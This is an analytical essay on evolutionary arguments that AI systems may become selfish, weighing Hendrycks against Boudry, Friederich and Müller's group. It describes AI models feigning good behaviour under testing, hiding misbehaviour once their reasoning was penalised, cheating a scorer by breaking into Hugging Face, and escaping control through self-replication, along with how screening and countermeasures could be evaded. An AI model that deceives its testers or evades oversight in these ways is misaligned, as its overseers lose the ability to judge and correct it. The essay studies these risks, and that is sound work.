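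In his lecture slides, Hendrycks describes the danger as a question of degree. He argues that once Lewontin's conditions hold, only the intensity of selection remains open, and that this depends on how much AI systems vary, how hard they compete and how quickly they change. But the danger also depends on which traits selection favours, since intense selection for accuracy and reliability would produce accurate and reliable systems. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that selection tends to produce selfishness.

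### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, even if the individual doesn't intend this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense because their mother is then ready sooner to have cubs with him, whether or not he understands that. A bee that dies after stinging an intruder protects relatives that carry the same genes, so Hendrycks counts its behaviour as selfish at the level of genetic information. For the same reason, an AI that helps other AI systems but not people is selfish by his definition.

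The definition is broad. Hendrycks's examples include an AI that does somebody's job and leaves that person unemployed, and one so charming that its users would object if anyone deleted it. A power loom that put weavers out of work would also qualify. By this definition, many AI systems are already selfish, and people have not lost control of them. The danger comes from narrower behaviour, such as deceiving people, gathering power and resisting shutdown. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that selfishness does not entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since either can reduce an agent's spread. An agent that hoards its resources may do worse than one that uses them to produce offspring. So even if selfish systems spread, someone still has to show that the dangerous kinds of selfishness get AI systems copied.

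Hendrycks also expects some AI systems to adopt spreading as a conscious goal. He argues that if they can edit their own values, those that value only their own spread will outcompete those that value anything else. This doesn't quite follow, because an agent with some other long-term aim could do whatever spreads it best in the meantime, like the schemers in Mallen's account of training. Selection would then not favour agents that value only their own spread over agents like this.

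### "Never break the law" against "don't get caught"

In Hendrycks's most concrete example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company gives its agent similar work but tells it not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones it could hide, so its best available plan is at least as profitable and sometimes more profitable.

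Suppose an illegal shortcut is worth £100,000 and the fine is £1 million. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected fine is £50,000 and the shortcut gains £50,000 on average. At 10% it gains nothing. At 20% it loses £100,000, so a well-informed agent that is willing to cheat obeys the law and does exactly as well as its law-abiding rival. Enforcement has removed the advantage of being willing to cheat without making it a disadvantage, so the willingness can persist until an opportunity arises. Hendrycks draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who similarly argued that thousands of generations of punishment failed to eliminate human aggression because aggressive people often restrained themselves when they were likely to be punished.

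The example leaves out the fact that many copies of a software agent share one reputation. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught in a given year. On average, ten copies will be caught, and the chance that none will be is less than 1 in 20,000. If a single scandal is enough to make customers drop the model, they will almost certainly drop it within the year. Customers may also worry that an agent willing to cheat outsiders will cheat them. Hendrycks's example is therefore most convincing where the harm is hard to trace or falls on people who are not customers.

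### How fast an advantage spreads

Even a small advantage can transform a population if nothing opposes it. Suppose that 1% of AI agents have some selfish trait and that each leaves 10% more copies per generation than an agent without it. At the start there is 1 agent with the trait for every 99 without it, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.10 each generation. The trait reaches half the population when

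1.10^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.10 ≈ 48 generations.

With the approximate generation times used earlier, that would be 12 years for leading models trained every three months, 48 days for variants fine-tuned daily, and 4 hours for prompts that take five minutes to test.

Screening can outweigh this advantage, as editing did in the earlier example of flattering agents. If people in each generation delete 15% of the copies that carry the trait, the ratio is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 per generation, and the trait declines.

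| Share of selfish copies deleted | Change in the ratio per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.10 | Half the population after 48 generations |
| 5% | × 1.045 | Half the population after 104 generations |
| 9.1% | × 1.00 | Stays at 1% |
| 15% | × 0.935 | Halves about every 10 generations |

In general, a trait with a copying advantage s dies out if screening removes more than s / (1 + s) of its carriers. For a 10% advantage, that threshold is one carrier in eleven, which is not hard to meet. Even a trait that doubled the rate of copying would decline if screening removed more than half of its carriers.

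But the calculation assumes that every selfish copy is equally easy to catch. Suppose one in a thousand behaves well whenever somebody tests it, and its copies inherit this habit. Screening at 15% still drives down the rest, but these copies keep their full 10% advantage. They begin as 0.001% of the population and reach half of it after about 121 generations. Screening has delayed the takeover, but it has also ensured that the agents taking over can pass the test. Whether screening works therefore depends less on the average share of selfish copies it catches than on whether any heritable trait lets an agent escape it.

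### Kin selection

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats feed neighbours that failed to find blood that night, and worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own. Biologists explain this cooperation by several mechanisms, and Hendrycks has to show that none of them would make AI systems cooperate with people.

The best-known explanation is kin selection. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if

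rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Roughly, r measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If an act costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three, helping a sibling pays, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 1. Helping a cousin does not, since 1/8 × 3 is only 0.375.

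Hendrycks argues that people and AI systems are too different for kin selection to help us. He says we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. (He states Hamilton's condition the wrong way round, but this does not affect his conclusion.) The comparison with cows is misleading because r, relatedness in Hamilton's sense, does not measure overall similarity. Two strangers share nearly all their DNA, yet their r is about zero. His conclusion is still correct, because people do not carry copies of a model's weights or prompts. The r between people and the model is therefore effectively zero, and no benefit to people could outweigh even a small cost to the model.

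Identical copies of an AI can have a relatedness (r) as high as 1, in which case selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more willing to accept replacement by a newer Gemini than by a Claude model, which would fit this pattern. But kin selection is unlikely to have caused this, since nobody has bred models for many generations in conditions that favoured helping relatives.

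### Reciprocity

Unrelated animals can also cooperate if help is likely to be returned. In direct reciprocity, the recipient returns the help. In indirect reciprocity, the helper gains a good reputation and others help it later. The biologist Martin Nowak derived a condition for each. Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation if the chance of another encounter exceeds c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. Indirect reciprocity can sustain it if the chance of knowing the other party's reputation exceeds the same ratio. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, the chance must be above 25% in each case.

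Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could work while people have something to offer. But he thinks that once AI systems are far more capable than people, they will have as little reason to trade favours with us as we have with ravens. Samuel Butler was more hopeful in his letter of 1863, where he supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine Butler's suggestion with a mathematical model. Each running copy of an AI either provides a service to people, which leaves it fewer resources for copying itself, or uses all its resources to copy itself. A lineage passes on its tendency to do one or the other. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours helpfulness only if the helpful lineage receives something its rivals do not. Making people better off is not enough. If a richer society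 builds more data centres, for example, every lineage can use them, including those that contributed nothing.

In the model, copies of an AI tend to fail together because they share weights and machines, and people decide which systems to restore. Helpfulness slows a lineage's growth a little in ordinary times but makes people more likely to rescue it after a failure. The following figures are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. In each ordinary generation, a selfish lineage doubles and a helpful one grows by a factor of 1.8. One generation in ten is a failure, and the table shows how many copies each original has left after ten generations.

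| What happens in the failure | Selfish lineage | Helpful lineage |
|---|---|---|
| People restore 10% of the selfish copies and 90% of the helpful ones | 51 | 179 |
| People cannot tell the two apart and restore 50% of each | 256 | 99 |
| The selfish lineage restores 90% of its own copies, and people restore 90% of the helpful ones | 461 | 179 |

The helpful lineage wins only if people can identify it and its rival cannot recover alone. Lo and Zhao derive a threshold for each condition when people provide only this kind of rescue. Selection favours no helpfulness if people's accuracy in choosing what to restore is below a minimum, even among AI systems that depend completely on people. It also favours none if AI systems' ability to restore themselves is above a maximum, even if people choose perfectly. When people provide other targeted rewards, the condition for full helpfulness resembles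 Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness.

The model supports Hendrycks's view that reciprocity could end when AI systems no longer need people. It also suggests that reciprocity could fail earlier. Checking which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. The number of AI copies may also outgrow people's capacity to restore them. In the model, however, AI lineages that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, these lineages become more exposed to failures, which reduces their numbers and the harm they do.

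These results are about equations based on the assumption that an AI is copied less when it helps people. The opposite is often true of commercial chatbots, which people copy because they are helpful.

### Selection between groups

A group of cooperators may outlast a group of cheats, even if a cheat does better than the cooperators in its own group. Darwin suggested that tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat other tribes. Hendrycks gives two reasons to doubt that selection between groups would protect people. First, a group of only AI systems would beat a group of AI systems and people unless the people added something. Second, selection between groups tends to make individuals kind to insiders and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

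An experiment with bacteria bears on whether the weaker partner has to contribute anything. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes 60 small communities that each began with equal numbers of two strains, one glowing red and the other green. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded 30 communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they discarded communities at random, green had completely replaced red after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived.

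The red bacteria contributed nothing except a colour that the experimenters chose to reward. Similarly, a rule that favoured organizations with people in important roles could keep people in those roles even if AI systems worked faster alone. But the experimenters were not competing and applied their rule without exception, whereas governments compete with one another and have reasons to relax such rules.

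Competition among people who use AI may produce a similar problem. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who use no AI, use it to complement their own skills, or use it as a substitute for them, and treats each strategy's expected payoff as its fitness. In this model, both ways of using AI beat using none, but people who let AI replace their skills can spread through a population of people who use it to add to them. The paper proposes selection between groups as a protection against this.

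### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary unit?

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", a closer relationship than any of those above. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. One of them became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Once partners can reproduce only together, neither can gain much by ruining the other. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in how people train AI systems that then influence human behaviour. In the future they describe, people would supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

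Rainey had earlier explained how this could begin. If a law required parents to copy the contents of their AI devices onto their children's devices, a family whose AI helped it raise more children would leave more copies of that AI. Selection would then act on the person and the AI together, without anyone having to build anything into human genes.

Today's AI systems do not spread in this way. A company offers the same chatbot to people with five children and people with none, so the model's success does not depend on whether its users reproduce. Human generations are also much longer than the time between models. At 25 years per generation, the 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment would take 875 years, while developers replace their models within months.

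This might happen faster through companies. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that businesses compete but do not normally have offspring. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to start a similar business elsewhere. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that reproduced most reliably, and these businesses would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

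Hochberg says that a merger would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organization. But Rainey warns that people, despite having created AI, could end up like the ancestors of mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. He adds that if AI systems reproduced independently before joining with people, the partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners to keep their interests aligned. A merger would address Hendrycks's worry that AI systems would have no use for people, but it could still leave people with little control.

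### Cowen's request for a model

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions through verbal argument alone, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen asked for a formal model that included two simple ideas.

Cowen mainly argued that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most employers do not look for ruthless assistants, so it is unclear why they would choose ruthless AI. He also suggested contracts that pay an agent by results. In economic theory, an agent that does not mind risk will work as hard as its employer could want if it bears all the gains and losses. An agent that dislikes risk will do somewhat less, and if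 it does nothing, people can stop investing in it.

The point about early selection is good, and Hendrycks partly anticipates it by listing usefulness among the traits that would help an AI spread. But he also lists the appearance of usefulness, which can please customers just as well if they cannot tell the difference. Contracts offer less protection because they work on agents that want the payment and have something to lose, and a present-day AI system owns nothing a court could take.

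Researchers have since built models in which people do much of the selecting. In Harris's model, evolution favours both ability and deception if deceiving the evaluators raises a design's score beyond what its ability earns. For instance, a design that earns 7 points for ability and 3 for deception beats an honest one that earns 8 for ability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would help against flattery, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test with an automatic scorer, so objective tests encourage deception too.

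Lo and Zhao also add human control to their model. They find that penalties have to be strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour, but if they are too strong, AI systems gain more by faking good behaviour or evading control than by complying. They cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued with it. Lo and Zhao also find that helpfulness established by control gradually disappears after the control ends, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

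Both models include Cowen's idea that people decide which AI systems spread, but this does not guarantee a good result in either. The models also do not support a general conclusion that selfish AI wins. The outcome depends on how accurately people can judge AI systems and how much those systems still need people, and nobody has measured either well enough to put reliable numbers into the equations.

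### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks does not consider selfish AI inevitable. He proposes three kinds of protection and describes weaknesses in all of them.

Developers can choose better training objectives, but an objective that looks sensible may reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same three targets than by finishing the race. Hendrycks also doubts that a very intelligent AI would work out the right morality for itself. That would require reason to be able to discover moral truths, those truths to be good for people, and the AI to act on them. He suggests that an AI could instead simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. If people thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be correct, its delegates would hold 40% of the seats. But an AI could still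 behave well in training and differently afterwards. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

Other protections would work inside the AI. Developers could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. They could also inspect a network's inner workings for signs of deception, though networks may prove too complex for anyone to inspect properly. An AI that could state only what it believed would be safer too, but Hendrycks warns that selection might favour systems that deceive themselves. Such a system could sincerely report that a dangerous plan was safe.

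Because safe individual systems can still produce bad results together, Hendrycks also wants institutions to restrain them. He recommends regulation like that of aviation, where regulators approve designs before anyone flies them, and international agreements to reduce competition. He also proposes a coalition of AI systems that would, with people's help, stop any single AI from seizing power. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members cooperated against people.

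Hendrycks would combine these measures so that each could catch what the others miss. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of dangerous systems would together miss only 2.7%. But if the same trick defeated all three, they would still miss 30%, and selection would favour systems that had learned it.

He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's control over which systems spread. He suggests designing AI systems so that they cannot work properly unless people are doing well, which would make their spread depend on human welfare. He thinks this might help for a while, but that selection may eventually undermine it, because a system that escaped the requirement would have an advantage over those still bound by it.

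## The reply that people breed AI systems

Hendrycks wants people to keep control over which AI systems spread. Boudry and Friederich think that people largely have it already, and that this control undermines his prediction of selfish AI. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient.

### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". When he argues that natural selection acts on AI systems, he uses the minimal meaning, which applies no matter who or what does the selecting. When he argues that it tends to produce selfishness, his evidence comes from wild animals, which evolved under blind selection, where nobody chose which animals would breed. Under blind selection, a drive to stay alive and gather resources nearly always increases an animal's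 number of offspring. Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will become selfish works only if selection favours selfishness even when people do the choosing.

Dogs show that selection need not produce selfishness. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs leave more puppies than others, yet many breeds are close to the opposite of selfish. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich write that "everything depends on the desires of the breeders," and breeders who wanted fighting dogs got them.

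Hendrycks discusses artificial selection in an appendix but sets it aside because, he says, the distinction between artificial and natural selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction is irrelevant to whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve. Hendrycks's appendix also likens dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. Invasive species spread because nobody controls their breeding, so the comparison assumes that nobody controls the breeding of AI systems either, which Boudry and Friederich dispute.

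Part of the disagreement is about what "selfish" means. Under Hendrycks's broad definition, a cocker spaniel's floppy ears might count as selfish, since they get spaniel genes copied. Boudry and Friederich grant that one could describe the genes as manipulating breeders by making cute puppies, but they call this description misleading because the breeders' tastes already explain the ears. Such language is useful mainly when nobody with real intentions is doing the selecting.

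The dog example refutes a general rule that selection produces selfishness, but Hendrycks also argues that companies will prefer agents willing to deceive and break rules, because those agents will earn more. A company can want these traits in an agent, just as a breeder can want a vicious dog.

### Control of reproduction

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models. Even when developers use an evolutionary search, they decide when to start and stop it and what to do with the result.

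Companies have less control over models whose weights have been published. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop those people from training new versions. People still do the copying, but no single person or company controls it the way a kennel owner controls which dogs breed.

Control over reproduction does not make an AI safe. An army could select AI weapons for lethality that would still be domesticated in this sense. Boudry and Friederich compare such weapons to the American Bully XL, a powerful dog breed that has sometimes attacked its owners. Their argument rules out inferring selfishness from selection, but it leaves open what an army, a criminal or a careless company might breed on purpose.

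An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. AI systems could go feral too if they copied themselves without supervision and the copies varied, and blind selection could then begin. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on this point, and they would expect many generations of competition for survival and resources to produce AI systems that have animal-like drives and resist being switched off. They borrow a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled park fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to reproduce.

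*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet many have returned to it. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they became the continent's largest land predators. A docile AI might similarly do poorly on its own at first, but its descendants would not necessarily stay docile.

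Boudry and Friederich add that even an AI beyond human control might not undergo blind selection. If it were intelligent enough, it could choose the traits of its successors deliberately. It would then be a breeder itself, and the result would depend on its goals. They don't claim this would be safe, only that natural selection would not explain a disaster caused by such an AI.

### Aviation and nuclear power

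Darwin described a case between deliberate breeding and blind selection, which he called unconscious selection. Farmers who kept their best animals gradually changed the breed without planning to. Markets can work in the same way. Each customer chooses a product for today's needs, and together their choices determine what sort of product survives. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask whether competition could produce dangerous AI even if nobody wanted it, and look for an answer in two older technologies.

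Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed. Engineers learned more about the physics and managing complex systems, and governments imposed rules. Airlines also had reason to investigate every accident because passengers avoided companies they did not trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

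Critics of nuclear power also predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich report that nuclear power instead became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, including those from accidents and waste. The estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core has fallen over the decades. They find a mixed record on the spread of nuclear weapons. Some states used help with civilian reactors to advance a weapons programme, while others gave up weapons plans in exchange for such help.

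These examples support Boudry and Friederich's limited conclusion that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers, regulators and courts penalize danger. Hendrycks accepts this too. Aviation also provides an example on his side, because competition helped to make one airliner more dangerous. When Airbus offered a more efficient airliner, Boeing responded by fitting new engines to an old design, the 737, instead of developing a new aircraft. Flight-control software that Boeing added to the new version contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators then helped to correct the problem by grounding the aircraft until Boeing had changed it.

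The nuclear example is better evidence about the effects of regulation than of competition. Regulators approve every reactor design, and the worst accident, at Chernobyl, happened in a state-run industry without commercial rivals. The nuclear and aviation industries also learned from accidents that everyone could see and that others were still able to respond to. Developers would learn much less from an AI failure that went unnoticed or was too large to recover from. An AI system might also behave more carefully when it is being inspected, which an airliner cannot do.

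### Many uses and hidden workings

Boudry and Friederich admit two differences that make AI harder to regulate. One is its range of uses. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and design against each. A general AI could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands or seize computers for itself. It could also cause harm in ways nobody has thought of, so regulators will probably miss some of the dangers.

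Boudry and Friederich nevertheless see no reason why a wide range of uses should favour selfishness. An AI with many uses has to satisfy many customers, testers and regulators, all of whom select with some foresight. This is a good reply to the idea that variety alone breeds selfish machines, but it is less convincing if a single trait helps in nearly every use. For instance, skill at hiding mistakes could improve an agent's ratings in accounting, programming and customer service, so selectors with very different aims could all favour it without intending to.

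The other difference is that engineers understand how a wing produces lift, but nobody can read a large network's weights and say what it will do. Boudry and Friederich reply that for thousands of years breeders chose animals and plants by their visible traits without knowing anything about DNA. Plant breeders still sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations in seeds, then keep whatever turns out well. Selection can be deliberate even when the selector does not understand how the trait arises.

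The two philosophers acknowledge that breeding without understanding has its own risks, and they mention potatoes that became poisonous during breeding. One American variety, Lenape, made excellent crisps but contained high levels of natural toxins, and growers stopped selling it in 1970, three years after its release. Nobody had selected for poison, and the potato had no drives. Its breeders still controlled its reproduction, so they could withdraw it once people found the problem, but withdrawal would be less reliable against a product that could hide its faults.

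### Feigned tameness

Unlike a potato, a capable AI might behave well because someone is testing it. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems with situational awareness because such systems will be more powerful. A system with situational awareness knows what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. It could work out which traits its selectors want and pretend to have them. If it were already selfish, it would have a reason to do so.

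Boudry and Friederich answer that the objection is close to circular. It assumes a selfish AI that hides its motives, but the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain where selfish motives come from. They also think a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this. They do not rule out a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI, but say it would not be a case of natural selection without such a build-up.

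The charge of circularity is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because training could supply the motive first. The motive need not be selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense, which requires an AI to value its own existence unconditionally. An agent has a reason to pass its developers' tests if it has almost any lasting goal that they would remove. This is the instrumental argument, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave outside the scope of their paper. The OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face attack is a partial example of what training can do, because its training reinforced cheating that nobody wanted. However, there is no public evidence that the model set out to mislead the people who would decide its future.

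Formal models of selection have not settled the matter. Lo and Zhao define an AI's alignment by its behaviour and how that behaviour affects reproduction, and their model does not represent the AI's inner goals. They acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection and adapt to it on purpose, or influence the institutions that judge them.

Selection can also produce deception in something that has no selfish intentions. In the rice fields of Asia, farmers weeding by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could tell apart from rice. The plants they overlooked set seed, and over many generations the weed came to look like young rice. The farmers had foresight and knew what they wanted to remove, but their weeding still favoured the plants they could not tell from rice. They never controlled the weed's breeding, however, so this is not a failure of domestication.

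Selection can also spread a trait that did not build up gradually. Spiegelman's resistant RNA arose by mutation and then outgrew the ordinary kind, which is natural selection by Lewontin's definition. Boudry and Friederich use a stricter idea of Darwinian evolution when they require slow accumulation. Their remark about countermeasures is more persuasive. Developers who discover that a model has been deceiving them can change the tests, examine its internal workings or discard the whole line, options that a farmer with a field full of weeds did not have. Whether feigned tameness spreads therefore depends on how often developers discover it.

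### Evolvable AI

On 20 April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's article "Evolvable AI". Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, contrasts a breeder scenario with an ecosystem scenario. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, an open environment determines which systems get copied, and human control erodes. The two scenarios closely match Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI.

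According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and his co-authors consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. They accept that current experiments in self-improvement mostly take place in closed test environments under human supervision. But they think selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem, and cite digital organisms that evolved into parasites and cheats.

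In their view, an AI could do great harm without being cleverer than people or hostile to them. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria that were simply good at spreading filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made much of the planet unlivable for earlier microbes. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that an efficient self-replicating AI system would likewise sooner or later use resources that people need to survive. *Robot Evolution* argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough to make physically evolving robots dangerous.

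### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with domestic animals mainly because AI developers breed for something different. In their account, farmers selected for traits such as more milk or larger grain, which did not help the animal or plant to escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because they have more of it. A breeder who keeps choosing the cleverest offspring may eventually be unable to manage them. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on their article, points out that nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than humans, so the history of breeding contains no test of this.

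Boudry's commentary "Domesticated, not feral" appeared in PNAS on 2 July, after he had published a longer version of his case. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. Programmers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control than before.

Chess programs show that a system can have ability without ambition, but they are good only at chess, which wouldn't help them get around human control. The skills that AI developers now reward include finding weaknesses in software, planning over many steps and understanding what people want to hear. These could all help an agent get around its controls, whether or not it wanted to, and the Hugging Face attack involved several of them.

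The opposing account of animal breeding is also too simple. People did select animals for traits that affect control, including tameness and obedience, two of the most important. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable. An AI developer can likewise select for ability and obedience together. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have identified a way in which selecting for ability could undermine obedience, but whether it does depends on how strongly developers select for each trait and how well they can measure it. Developers can score a maths answer far more reliably than obedience in situations that have not yet arisen.

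### Many breeders with different aims

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people select among versions of a model, as they can when its weights are published. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." A company may train a model to be docile, but a social media platform may then choose the version that keeps users engaged, and a criminal may choose the version that evades filters.

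Boudry replies that domestication was never centralized. Thousands of medieval farmers with different preferences produced the varieties of crops, and different owners bred dogs for different traits. He thinks having a variety of selectors makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He doesn't deny that some of these selectors will have bad aims. He says an AI bred to be addictive would be like a cigarette, which can kill its users even though the harmful intentions belong to the tobacco company.

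Selectors' conflicting preferences, such as for long or short answers, tend to cancel out, but shared preferences do not. If every platform keeps the agents that users find hardest to give up, that trait can spread everywhere, even if the agents differ in all other respects. This would still be domestication in Boudry's sense, but that might matter little to people who lost control of their habits to such a system.

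Boudry's argument is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard as a step towards an ecosystem. He points out that its researchers kept control of the tests. The system's agents can propose an open-ended range of changes, but the researchers decide what counts as success.

### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics make resistance more common because they kill ordinary bacteria and leave resistant ones with less competition. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any control on evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will likewise select for the ability to get around it. Boudry accepts this for AI systems that have already gone feral, and thinks they would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

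The claim about 100% is too strong, however. Vaccination against smallpox never reached everyone or protected everyone it reached, but it eradicated the disease. A population dies out if each member leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average, unless a resistant variant appears first.

Suppose that people's countermeasures leave each feral program with an average of half a surviving copy per generation. A population of 10,000 falls to 5,000, then 2,500, and produces about 10,000 more copies in total before it disappears. In general, the number of further copies about equals the number at the start. The risk then depends on how many there were and how often a copy happens to be able to escape the countermeasures. These are invented figures:

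| Programs at the start | Share of copies able to escape | Expected number of escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Imperfect control can therefore succeed against a small outbreak and fail against a large one. The last row matters most for AI. A simple virus that copies itself exactly would never produce a variant that escapes control. An AI that could study the countermeasures and rewrite its own code might find a way around them after a few attempts, so even a small outbreak could be dangerous. *Evolving AI* argues more generally that such systems would not have to wait for the right mutation.

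The comparison is weaker for AI systems whose reproduction people still control. A doctor cannot choose which surviving bacteria will divide, but a developer who deletes the models that fail a safety test can also refuse to copy any that passed, or rebuild from an older version. Selection for evasion can still occur if the developer trusts the test too much, but it is easier to interrupt.

### The dispute over precaution

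In *Reply to Boudry*, published alongside Boudry's commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They conclude that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

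In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that caution can do harm too. He blames it for opposition to nuclear energy, which allowed deaths from fossil-fuel pollution to continue, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop genetically engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He is more sympathetic to a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended for extreme and irreversible risks.

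The Rio principle supports less than Müller and his co-authors claim. It covers "cost-effective" measures, so it requires some weighing of costs, and it does not require governments to plan for the worst case that any expert considers possible. A ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which Boudry supports, does fit the principle because it would sacrifice few benefits.

Müller and colleagues also argue that even breeding under human control could go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Testers would need about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in a million. Yet 10,000 copies each doing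 1,000 tasks a day would average ten such failures daily.

Boudry replies that until recently all breeders judged by phenotype. That is true, but a dog breeder's mistakes usually affected one litter at a time. A flaw in a model is present in every copy, and a developer may release millions of copies before anyone finds it. However, developers can run the same model through millions of tests, which no breeder could do with a dog.

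The exchange about deception returns to the question of where selfishness would come from. Müller and colleagues say it makes no difference whether deception evolved or came from training. Either way, it could give an AI leverage over people, which the AI might use to become able to make varied copies of itself. Uncontrolled evolution would then follow. This avoids the circularity that Boudry and Friederich complained of, because the deception comes from training and selection begins only after people have lost control.

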